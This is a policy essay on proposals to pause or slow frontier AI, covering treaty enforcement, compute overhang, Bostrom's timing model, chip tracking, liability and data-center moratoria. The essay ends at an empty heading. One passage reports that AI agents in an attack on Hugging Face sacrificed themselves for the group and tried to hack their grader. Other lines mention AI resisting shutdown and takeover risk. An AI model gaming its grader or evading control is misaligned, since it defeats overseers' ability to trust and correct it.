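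The drafters' precedents are only partly encouraging. The computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Fifteen years later, both countries still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites, so sabotage may only gain time. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with. China and the United States do, so a strike on a data center in either country could start a nuclear war, whatever the treaty's terms on retaliation.

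The draft's dispute procedure has a similar weakness. A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's council can then demand that it give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The other country would then have to act alone and defend its action to the council afterward. The treaty is therefore weaker against these two countries, which are the most able to build superintelligence, than against small ones.

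### Would anyone destroy their own data centers?

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes a threat for the United States and China that it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the data centers that the other built after the deal. The new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival government. The United States could also build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China could build in Canada, so that the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's territory. If the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

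*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that this is only half a deal because it has no real procedure for making decisions. Kokotajlo expects the two governments to settle most disputes through ordinary bargaining, including threats such as tariffs. He wants destruction to have such severe consequences that nobody would use it except to stop something even worse.

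The threat is also harder to believe because carrying it out would require such large sacrifices. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that fear of retaliation, which keeps countries from launching nuclear weapons, would under Plan A keep them from punishing a cheat. If the United States cheated, China would have to sacrifice its own new data centers to stop it, and probably its newest chip factories and robots as well. The Americans might already have copied their best model to a safe place. Forethought estimates that China would then have a tenth of America's computing power, down from half.

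In a simplified example, China would lose everything if an American project ended in disaster, and it could try to stop the project only by giving up part of its own wealth. The table shows how likely China would have to consider a disaster for the attempt to be worthwhile.

| Share of its wealth China gives up | If destruction always stops the project | If it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% |
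| 50% | 50% | 67% |

The more the economy depends on AI, the more afraid other countries would have to be before they acted, so the threat would become less credible as the new data centers became more powerful. Kokotajlo concedes that other countries might not dare to act if a project looked probably safe. He thinks that would still be much better than today's race, because everyone would have had years to study the risks.

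Governments might also have very little time to decide. Under Plan A, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so one that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centers without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but an error could then destroy much of the world's industry. Forethought leans toward freezing the growth of computing power instead and letting AI improve slowly through better methods.

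### Who would hold the power?

Institutions that can cut a country off from chips or authorise an attack on it could themselves be dangerous. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, raised a related objection to FLI's 2025 statement. He argued that nobody could prove superintelligence safe unless some institution was allowed to develop it, and that governments would probably run that institution. A ban could therefore lead to a state monopoly on superintelligence.

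Ball's objection is strongest against the proposals for a joint international laboratory. MIRI's draft would postpone such a laboratory, but it would still put two governments in charge of everyone else's AI, with broad discretion over what counts as dangerous. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that warnings about AI should not be used as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with China. A treaty that protected existing models and denied chips to outsiders could easily entrench those labs.

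Supporters of a treaty reply that the race concentrates power too. The AI Futures Project, like MIRI's drafters, expects a tiny group, or even one person, to command the first superintelligence that obeys its makers. Kokotajlo adds that people who want the United States to win because it is a democracy should worry whether it would remain one. Treaty officials could keep others from building superintelligence but would not have one themselves.

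That is a good reply if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. If it is decades away, the race would concentrate much less power in the meantime, and governments would have created embargoes and a right to attack for little benefit. Forethought warns that Plan A could itself leave the world with a single dictator, because China would gain so much computing power and research under the plan that it might win a race if the deal collapsed. Forethought still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination.

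## Would a pause make things worse?

Some critics would object to a pause even if every country agreed to it and inspectors could confirm that they all kept to it. They argue that a pause would lead to a dangerous jump in capability when it ended, deprive safety researchers of the models they need, let people die of diseases that AI could have cured, or never end.

### Stockpiled chips and ideas

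During a pause on large training runs, companies could keep buying chips and researchers could keep inventing better methods. As soon as the pause ended, a company could use several years' worth of both to train one model. Critics call this stockpile a compute overhang.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) estimates the effect of better chips alone. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause and 256-fold over twenty years. Belrose thinks sudden jumps in capability cause almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. When each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can find its faults and use older, well-tested models to help check it. After a large jump, the new model may outwit both its makers and the older models.

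Better methods would add to the jump. Suppose that before a pause, the computing power of the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, for a combined growth of 15-fold a year. Governments then stop large runs for three years. Companies buy fewer chips and researchers can test ideas only on small models, so the computing power available for one run only doubles each year and methods improve 1.5-fold. Combined growth falls to threefold a year, or 27-fold over the pause.

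| What governments do | Jump when the pause ends | The same jump in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stop large training runs only | 27-fold | 15 |
| Also stop companies adding chips | 3.4-fold | 5 |
| Also stop research on methods | None | 0 |
| Stop large runs only, then raise the limit gradually | None | Spread over almost three years |

Under these assumptions, each year of pause stores up about five months of progress. The danger is that this progress would come all at once when the pause ends. Even after that jump, AI would be much weaker than if nobody had paused, because the product would have grown 3,375-fold in three years without the pause.

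In the last row, governments let the product grow tenfold a year after the pause, which is slower than it grew before. Belrose objects that even with a gradual restart, the hardware that companies may legally use would improve faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if the restart has to bring AI back to where it would have been, but governments don't have to aim for that. Belrose's doubt that politicians would follow a careful schedule is a better objection, because companies with idle chips would lobby hard for a faster one.

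PauseAI calls the overhang a serious concern in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, though it thinks there are strong arguments that one is unlikely. It also supports pausing relevant improvements in chips and methods. A limit on the number of chips would remove most of the jump in the example. It would also reduce another effect Belrose describes, in which existing models improve as chips get cheaper because people can afford to have them try more ideas and check more of their own work.

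Belrose expected AI to progress gradually if nobody paused. That was a reasonable forecast in 2023, but Amodei now writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. Critics of a pause therefore have to compare the jump in AI capabilities after a pause with the jump that might come without one.

### Does safety research need new models?

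Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they test it, find the faults and try again. Belrose argues that a pause would interrupt this process, because alignment researchers could test their ideas only on models that companies could already align fairly well.

Belrose's evidence comes from the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had no general model to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. MIRI led much of that work and, by Belrose's account, has since admitted that it failed. Belrose contrasts this with later work on large language models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of people's ratings to turn them into helpful assistants. This work arguably made the models more capable too. Belrose concludes that safety and capability research are almost inseparable, and that a pause would bring another "winter" in which researchers would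 believe plausible but false theories because they couldn't test them.

Amodei agrees about 2023. He writes that the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them, which is behaviour nobody could have studied in GPT-4.

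Together, these arguments suggest that researchers would have learned much less from a pause in 2023 than from one today. The objection is now fairly weak against a short pause that leaves existing models in use. It still applies fully to Stop AI's demand, because researchers can't study models that governments have destroyed.

Events since 2023 also give reason to doubt some of Belrose's optimism. Researchers had the stronger models Belrose wanted them to have, yet OpenAI's chief scientist wrote this year that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Belrose also thought that if an AI secretly planned to kill people, training would almost certainly make it less likely to do so, because the training algorithm acts on everything inside the network. The agents' attack showed that training can leave a system willing to do serious things its developers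 never wanted, though it was not a secret plot to kill people.

Nobody knows how long researchers could keep doing useful work with today's models. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects the research to take many years, even if AI speeds it up. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. But if the research takes that long, Belrose's objection could apply again, because after several years researchers may have learned most of what they can from the models of 2026.

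*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, argues for restraint in stages, so that developers have enough time at each stage to make sure the AI they build in the next one won't destroy humanity. This reasoning seems to favour several pauses, with some progress between them, over one long halt.

PauseAI responds that researchers could learn from the larger training runs its proposed agency approves, although they would still have to ensure each system is safe before training it. If alignment research stalls altogether, PauseAI suggests using other technologies to try to make people more intelligent. That might work, but it would probably take decades.

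### The people who would die waiting

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even a short delay in AI development could be fatal for people whose diseases would otherwise have become curable in time to save them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose early warnings about the dangers of AI were influential, has turned this argument into a mathematical model. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

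His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that it kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

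That comparison is relevant to a permanent ban. For a pause, Bostrom asks how long to wait while research makes superintelligence safer. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but more people die before they can benefit. If the risk falls by a constant percentage each year, the delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), and *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400). The continuous rate of decline, *r*, is about 0.105 if the risk falls 10% a year and 0.693 if it falls 50%. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is not to wait.

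| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best length for a delay depends heavily on how fast research reduces the risk. A short delay is enough if research reduces it quickly. If research barely helps, waiting mostly means that more people die. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

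The formula also implies a level of risk at which people should stop waiting. This threshold is about 3% if the risk halves each year, 19% if it falls by a tenth each year, and 69% if it falls by a hundredth each year. Few people would accept a 69% chance of extinction because safety research was going slowly. The threshold is that high because the model counts only people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within a century anyway.

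Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by assuming that people value each future year 3% less than the one before. The best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year then rises from eight months to 2.6 years. He also expects safety research to go fastest once AGI exists, with very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. He therefore advises moving quickly until AGI is ready, then pausing briefly before using it widely. This is nearly the opposite of PauseAI's demand to stop before anyone has built such a system. Bostrom's pause would require companies to keep a finished AGI under control while they study it.

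### How much does Bostrom's model prove?

One reply is that if future generations matter too, extinction would be far worse than a delay. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk. In a comment on the forum version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. That paper's result still matters for politics, because voters and governments rarely give people in the distant future much weight.

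Even if only existing people count, the model probably overstates the harm of a short pause. It assumes that about 2.5% of them die each year from the start. The actual rate is about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million deaths a year (170,000 a day), because most people have decades left. With that lower rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is around a decade instead of eight months. The best delay similarly rises to about 11 years if the model assumes that superintelligence extends life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400.

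About 0.75% of people die each year, so even if superintelligence would end all deaths immediately, a one-year pause saves lives overall if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Amodei's forecast for an extra year or two would easily meet that standard if the risk is now 10% or more. A long delay has to lower the risk by much more. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, up to 620 million people could die in the meantime, although the advanced AI that the plan allows would presumably save some of them.

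*AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a pause can be right even if the risk of ruin is only 5%, while accepting that people would die preventable deaths during it. If only people alive today count, a five-year pause would have to eliminate about three quarters of that 5% risk to be justified. That is a large reduction to expect from five years of research, so when the risk is this low, the argument is much stronger if future people count too.

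Much medical AI work could also continue during a pause. PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer, from its rule about safety guarantees, and researchers could keep using existing general models to look for drugs. Bostrom acknowledges that medical progress without AGI would favour a longer wait. In his example, doctors expect to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for AGI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would now. But nobody knows whether narrow AI could achieve anything close to that reduction.

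In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström finds it abhorrent to argue for accelerating AI in present circumstances. At 58, he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's model suggests that older people should generally want superintelligence sooner, but that depends on how dangerous they think it is, and Häggström evidently thinks it is very dangerous.

### A pause that nobody ends

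The LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks a pause now would probably mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence. The essay attributes AI progress to steadily improving chips and a huge rise in investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so it would be difficult to restart once investors lost confidence, and only improving chips would be left to drive progress after a pause. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

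Losing the investment would slow AI down. At the rates used above, the computing power of the largest training runs grows tenfold in about 17 months. If companies spent the same amount each year and relied on cheaper chips, that would take just over eight years. Training runs would still grow, but many campaigners would welcome the slower pace.

This scenario also conflicts with the worry about stockpiled chips. If investors abandoned AI, companies would not spend the pause buying chips for a huge training run afterward. A pause could cause either problem, but is unlikely to cause both in a severe form.

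Three weeks before wolajacy's essay appeared, Katja Grace answered the general worry that a pause could become permanent. She compares it to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people won't forget about it. She also finds it strange to make a huge sacrifice so that people today can make the decision, as if later generations would be less able to make it.

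Her reply deals well with forgetting, but people can remember a technology and still reject it. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Officials could put off superintelligence in the same way, because on any given day the danger is immediate and most of the benefits are far away. If most of the people in charge were always healthy and comfortable, each new group might prefer to wait a little longer.

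History gives some support to both sides. Biologists resumed their work on recombinant DNA soon after the Asilomar conference. AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again around 1990, and recovered both times, although it took years. But Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and most were still closed more than a decade later. These closures happened even though nuclear power has obvious benefits and remained well known in both countries.

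However, other countries kept building reactors, while under a global pause no country could keep training frontier models and show the others the benefits. That makes a permanent halt more likely than the nuclear examples suggest. But the potential benefits of superintelligence are also much larger than those of one source of electricity, so the pressure to resume would be greater.

### PauseAI's own list of failures

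PauseAI lists about a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. It admits that a pause could come too early and deprive people of some of the benefits of AI. But it thinks the danger is already great enough to justify one, and cites Stuart Russell's advice that people facing an uncertain deadline should plan for the earliest possible date. It adds that a treaty could take years to come into force.

Bostrom worries that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. *AI pause the case for ASAP* replies that one successful pause would make another much more likely, and that nobody can stop AI development at exactly the right moment, because stopping takes time. Both effects are plausible. A second pause would probably be easier to win if the first produced visible safety research, and harder if the first caused a recession and achieved little.

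PauseAI tries to prevent a pause that is too short or too long by stating in advance the condition for ending it. This gives officials less excuse for delay, but it doesn't help if nobody ever meets the condition.

The group also acknowledges that companies that care less about safety could use a pause to catch up with the leaders. It considers this a fair objection to a fixed-length pause, but not to its own proposal, which would still prevent anyone from building an unsafe system after the pause ended. That answer depends on the safety test still working when many more companies can build frontier models.

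PauseAI's most important concession is that governments will probably compromise, and that a pause which isn't exactly what it wants "might end up being worse than having no pause at all". A national pause or a poorly enforced treaty might let a worse country reach AGI first. PauseAI's remedy is to be consistent and clear about what it wants, which may help a little, but a campaign group doesn't control what legislators do with its ideas. Bostrom adds a compromise that seems quite likely, an exemption for national security, which could move AI work from companies to armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight.

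PauseAI still considers pausing too late the most likely failure of all.

### Short pauses, long pauses and permanent bans

How much each objection matters depends mainly on the length of the halt.

| Objection | Up to two years | Ten years or more | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled chips and ideas | Minor: up to about ten months of progress at once | Serious, unless governments also limit chips and research | No jump while the ban holds, but perhaps a huge one if it collapses |
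| Safety research needs new models | Weak, if existing models stay in use | Stronger as researchers learn less from old models | Matters only if someone breaks or repeals the ban |
| Delayed or lost benefits | Up to 0.75% of people die each year | Very large, unless the pause greatly reduces the risk | People lose whatever only the banned systems could provide |
| The pause never ends | Unlikely, but governments could extend it | A real possibility | This is what supporters want |

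If weaker AI can cure most diseases, a ban on superintelligence alone would do less harm than the last column suggests. Stop AI's ban would do more harm, because it covers nearly all the general models that medical researchers now use.

A short pause can also turn into a long one. Bostrom thinks this is least likely when a leading company stops alone, since it has no reason to keep waiting once a competitor catches up. He considers it most likely under a strictly enforced global treaty, because development couldn't continue anywhere. He suggests the United States and China could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centers are idle.

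## Smaller demands short of a pause

Even a short suspension with inspectors at the biggest data centers would require chip records and legal powers that governments mostly lack, and no government is close to ordering one. Pause groups therefore also ask for smaller measures that would make AI development easier to stop, show people why they might want to stop it, slow the companies down, or leave lawmakers free to act later. Many of these measures also have supporters who don't want a pause.

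### Knowing where the chips are

Governments need to know where AI chips are before they can switch them off. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to come with some way to detect whether smugglers have diverted them. The options include inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

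The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, endorses the bill as a way to keep chips from China. It cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024. Its argument concerns national security rather than a pause, but Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that records of where exported chips went could later help inspectors verify a treaty. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows the Commerce Department to keep such records but doesn't require it to.

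Rehman, who supports a pause treaty and has no legal training, also compared that version with the original and found much longer deadlines.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Officials assess better mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
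| Officials require the better mechanisms they find appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

It could take up to about four years after the bill passed for better mechanisms to be required. If the number of AI chips outside the United States doubled every year, exporters would by then have shipped 15 chips without those mechanisms for every chip abroad today.

Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, had privately assured him they could do the tracking. They never put this in writing.

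A pause treaty would need more than the bill provides, because the bill covers only exported chips and not the American data centers where most frontier training happens. Beijing also objects to the bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Records that the United States collects to contain China might help inspectors later, but they could also make Chinese leaders less willing to let inspectors in.

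The chip bill is probably the smaller demand closest to becoming federal law. In early December, negotiators were still deciding whether to include it in the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

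Governments would also need to know how the chips are being used. European and Californian law already makes developers document or report on very large models, and the AI company employees who signed July's statement asked the US government to support work on the tools for pacing. The data center bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez would require the Energy Department to publish the energy use of every AI data center each quarter, and would let officials inspect the sites and issue subpoenas. Those reports could help treaty inspectors even after construction resumed.

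### Bringing dangers to light

Transparency laws have advanced further than the other smaller measures. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. Neither law requires a company to stop training after an incident.

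These laws could lead to a pause only by changing people's minds. There is some evidence that bad news can do this, since Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his reasons for wanting to pace AI. But a year of reports with nothing alarming in them would reassure people, even if the companies hadn't looked hard for problems.

Employees may know about dangers that a company leaves out of its reports. PauseAI wants incentives for whistleblowers, and a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) urges Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The letter warns that this protection would be much less useful if Congress also overrode state AI laws, because employees would then have few violations to report.

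Campaigners also want outsiders to test the models. PauseAI US, which is separate from the global PauseAI organisation, tells its volunteers to ask members of Congress for a treaty and for public statements about extinction risk. It suggests support for Senator Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act as a more moderate request. The Act would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill was stuck in a Senate committee this spring and will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

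ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 MPs and peers support this request, which is far milder than the group's plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Anthropic and OpenAI have already voluntarily agreed to admit outside evaluators.

Public pressure may have helped in at least one case. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by PauseAI UK, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few months later, Google gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody has shown that the letter caused this, and the company did not slow down.

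### Lawsuits and copyright

PauseAI UK is campaigning for a law that would make AI companies legally responsible when their models enable severe harm, such as attacks on national infrastructure. It cites a single operator who used commercial AI in February 2026 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal data on 195 million people. In June it invited supporters to press their MPs for a bill. The global organisation's 2024 proposal is broader and would make developers liable for any crime someone commits with their systems, which could include ordinary fraud.

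Liability slows development if companies delay risky models to avoid paying damages. This should work fairly well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but less well for the disasters that pause groups fear most. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If the disaster were extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Compulsory insurance could help when the damage would exceed the company's worth, since an insurer might refuse to cover the model, but it couldn't solve the problem that nobody can sue after extinction.

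PauseAI also wants to ban training on copyrighted material, partly to slow progress toward superintelligence. Copyright automatically covers nearly all recent books, articles and web pages, so a strict ban would remove most of the text developers now use. The effect would be much smaller if companies could buy licences. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, and it has still grown enormously since. Developers could also train new models on text generated by older ones, unless the ban covered that too.

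Enforcing such a ban would require knowing what data companies train their models on. A California law makes developers publish summaries of their training data, but a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives would override it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### Moratoria on new data centers

The idea of a national moratorium on data centers came from environmentalists. Food & Water Watch called for one in October 2025, and one of its directors told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed it out of hand. Five months later, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that they described as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office.

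The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws regulating both AI and new data centers. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and make AI companies share their wealth. They would also have to stop new data centers from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, require them to create union jobs, and let nearby communities reject them. At least one of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly.

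This exit condition has little to do with whether anyone can control advanced AI. Congress could satisfy safety researchers and still have to keep the moratorium because of electricity bills. It could also meet all the conditions without anyone solving alignment, because the bill requires government approval of products but doesn't restrict training.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, but it was unlikely to pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). States and towns have gone further. On 14 July, Hochul made New York the first state to halt large new data centers (those needing more than 50 megawatts), according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium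 on data centers* (2026) reports that the halt lasts up to a year and that the state cited the environment and the electricity grid as its reasons. Maine's legislature had already passed an 18-month halt, but the governor vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt one project.

In November, 41 local measures to restrict data centers were on the ballot in 10 states. Only one town voted in favour of data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Texas elected Gina Hinojosa as governor, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, as Ruddock notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

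These votes are weak evidence of support for an AI pause. Voters were concerned about electricity costs and local control as well as the rapid expansion of AI, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Someone who votes against a noisy data center nearby may still be happy to use a chatbot that runs in another state.

### Would frontier training just move?

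Policy advocate Nat Purser argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that a moratorium would mostly send construction elsewhere. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and companies kept building in the region, putting billions of dollars into Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser expects an American moratorium to have the same effect, probably benefiting the Gulf states among others.

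Singapore is a small country that doesn't control the supply of AI chips, so its experience is a better guide to New York's moratorium than to a national one. The Gulf could not replace the American industry soon. Purser cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow in five years from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts, about 6% of what the United States already has. But frontier training needs only a few very large sites. If each H100 chip takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, one gigawatt would run roughly 700,000 of them, with more than half the computing power of Colossus 2.

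Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to prevent such a move with a bill that would ban the export of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands from Congress. Hardly any country has such laws, so American suppliers would lose most of their foreign customers for AI chips on the day the bill passed, while customers at home could not build data centers to house new ones. The effect would be much closer to a worldwide freeze on computing power than the bill's title suggests. Purser objects that the bill would use American influence over chips to impose labour and environmental priorities on unwilling countries, and that long-lasting export controls encourage countries such as China to make their own chips.

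| Moratorium | Where companies could go | Likely effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| One town or county | The next county | Almost none |
| New York's, above 50 megawatts | Another state, or smaller sites | Almost none |
| National, without export controls | The Gulf or Southeast Asia | Some delay while companies build abroad |
| National, with the bill's export ban | Existing data centers | Much slower growth in computing power, except in China |

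Even in the last case, training would continue. Colossus 2 alone could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 10 days at the speed assumed in earlier examples. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to training. A company that raised the share of its chips used for training from a fifth to four fifths would gain as much as it would from about 10 months of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year, but it would lose most of its income. A national moratorium would therefore begin to limit the largest training runs after perhaps a year or two, and it would not stop training methods from improving.

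### Keeping states free to act

Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Pause groups have good reason to worry about it. PauseAI's proposal suggests that California could impose a pause, since most leading AI companies are there, but the state could not do so if Congress barred states from regulating AI development.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws since 2025. In July of that year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. Later attempts to add a ban to the defence act also failed, and in December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. FLI considers the order fairly weak without support from Congress, and notes that the White House has since asked Congress to write preemption into law.

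The bipartisan House bill would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. If it passed early in 2027, the bar on state regulation would last until 2030, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. The bill would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to ArcaMax. Its sponsors say that the federal government can set better standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

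Supporters of preemption want a single set of rules. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* argues that hundreds of differing state bills threaten national security and competitiveness, and that Congress should suspend some state laws while it prepares a national framework. This argument is reasonable for companies that sell the same product in 50 states, but less convincing for frontier safety, which concerns a handful of companies that can afford to follow three states' rules.

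People who want AI regulation disagree about how much preemption of state law to accept in exchange for federal rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thinks that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, writing in Fortune (2026), worries that a fight over preemption will block federal rules the manager thinks the country needs.

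### The lists get longer

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows that campaigners have moved well beyond a single demand. It dates from a January meeting in New Orleans and contains 33 principles. One repeats FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and another would forbid AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. Most of the others concern matters such as children's attachment to chatbots, labels on AI-generated content, monopolies, privacy and legal personhood for AI.

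More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so they can sign without accepting every one. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, signed, but his signature doesn't commit Microsoft to anything. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, added a statement that supports the spirit of the principles but lists eight further policies. These include stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in AI research, and none of them mentions superintelligence.

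Street protesters' demands have also grown. A coalition that marched through London in February wanted a global pause and citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions would bind the government, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). Marchers on 14 November added demands about jobs, schools, military use and biology laboratories run by AI. The demand about laboratories is close to the original fear of catastrophe, because an AI system that can run its own experiments might need little human help to make a dangerous virus. Keeping AI out of schools, by contrast, would not require a government to delay any training runs.

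Not every group has followed. When PauseAI Deutschland held a rally in Berlin on 1 November, it had one main demand, an international agreement.

A longer list of demands attracts more allies, but it may not be necessary for winning over the public. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 73% wanted to protect children from manipulative AI and 72% wanted companies to be legally responsible for harm. Prohibiting superintelligence until somebody proves it safe, the most radical of the three demands, was almost as popular, at 69%. The longer list is probably more useful for recruiting organisations, since a union or a church group needs a reason to spend time and money on AI.

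### Steps toward a pause, or cover for the companies?

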